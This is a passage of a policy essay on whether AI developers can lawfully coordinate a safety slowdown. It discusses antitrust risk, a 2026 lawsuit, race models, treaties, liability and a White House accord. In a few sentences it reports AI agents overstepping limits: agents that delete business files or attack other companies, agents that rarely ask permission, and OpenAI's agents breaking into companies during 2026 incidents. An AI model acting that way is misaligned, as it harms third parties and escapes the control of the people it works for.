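Competition law makes it risky for companies to remove the pressure themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

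He examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are told and pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but so is the pressure to comply. A binding agreement would restrain the companies more but be much easier to attack in court. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall between the two in both restraint and legal risk. A plaintiff would cite as evidence the same commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective.

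Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The evidence from garages suggests that competition can reduce honesty in some markets, but the Court left exceptions to Congress.

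Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, not leaked documents. It says the companies' alleged slowdown agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. In late October, the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case and go to arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown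 Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

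Kanter is probably right about much of that work. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. Mondaq notes that this doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown requires. Sharing threat information also has an advantage over a pause in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where companies take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. A warning about a software flaw need not reveal how good anyone's next model is, whereas verifying a pause would probably require companies to reveal a good deal.

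Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires every leading developer to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies could then stop together without conspiring, and none would have to trust the others to stop voluntarily. Amodei likewise calls regulation the most effective method because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. But Felstead considers such a law the least likely option in the near term.

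### The case for carrying on

Some opponents of a slowdown think that the developers want a cartel. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) argues that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect OpenAI and Anthropic from all their rivals, including makers of open models. The American Conservative adds that only large, established companies could easily afford heavy regulation. As the German petrol stations show, companies can benefit from weaker competition at their customers' expense. A slowdown would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, so customers could lose even if the safety concerns were sincere.

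The objection has less force against an agreement limited to safety precautions. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a joint limit on addictive features can help both users and platforms. A joint limit on testing shortcuts might work similarly, since each developer takes them partly to keep up with the others. A general limit on how fast models improve is harder to defend on those grounds, because customers are paying for better models.

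In September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (2026). Like OpenAI's pauses, the delay shows that a company can hold back by itself, but not that companies will do so often enough, or for long enough, when a competitor is about to overtake them.

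President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these statements imply a level of enmity, e, close to its maximum. If governments believe them, an agreement among American companies would leave the rivalry between countries in place.

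The same article describes a recent two-player model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The players decide whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it expects a worse catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. This suggests that sharing evidence of accidents with China might do more to bring about a pause than export controls, though the model doesn't cover whether Chinese officials would believe the evidence.

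A treaty would also be hard to verify. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions. China has also been hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

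### Where AI differs from a feed

AI developers have some reasons for caution that social media platforms lack. A platform still earns money from someone who regrets an hour of scrolling, but a business can cancel its contract with an AI developer and sue if the developer's agent deletes the business's files or attacks another company. Businesses can also test a model on their own work before they buy it, whereas most people never compare two feeds systematically. If safety failures drive customers away, competition may reward care, as it did for the advertisers who avoided bad websites.

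It is unclear how many customers, if any, left OpenAI over the 2026 incidents. Customers may also encourage less restraint, since a company that wants its software written quickly may prefer an agent that rarely stops to ask permission. Much of the possible harm would fall on people who are not customers. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into had no say in the test, and customers happy with ChatGPT had little reason to leave on their behalf.

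Making developers pay for such harm would help without requiring rivals to agree on anything. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Task Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If each company expected to pay for the damage its models caused, it would be less tempted to cut corners, even in a race. Liability works less well for the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, one so large that the company responsible could never pay for it.

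Governments can also set common rules, and they are much more involved in AI than they were in social media feeds when those grew. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. Its terms include internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. On 3 December, the signatories agreed to have the team and auditor in place by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

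The accord reduces what a company loses by monitoring its models carefully, because its main American competitors have promised to do the same. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers of control limits how fast companies develop new models or reduces the reward for being first.
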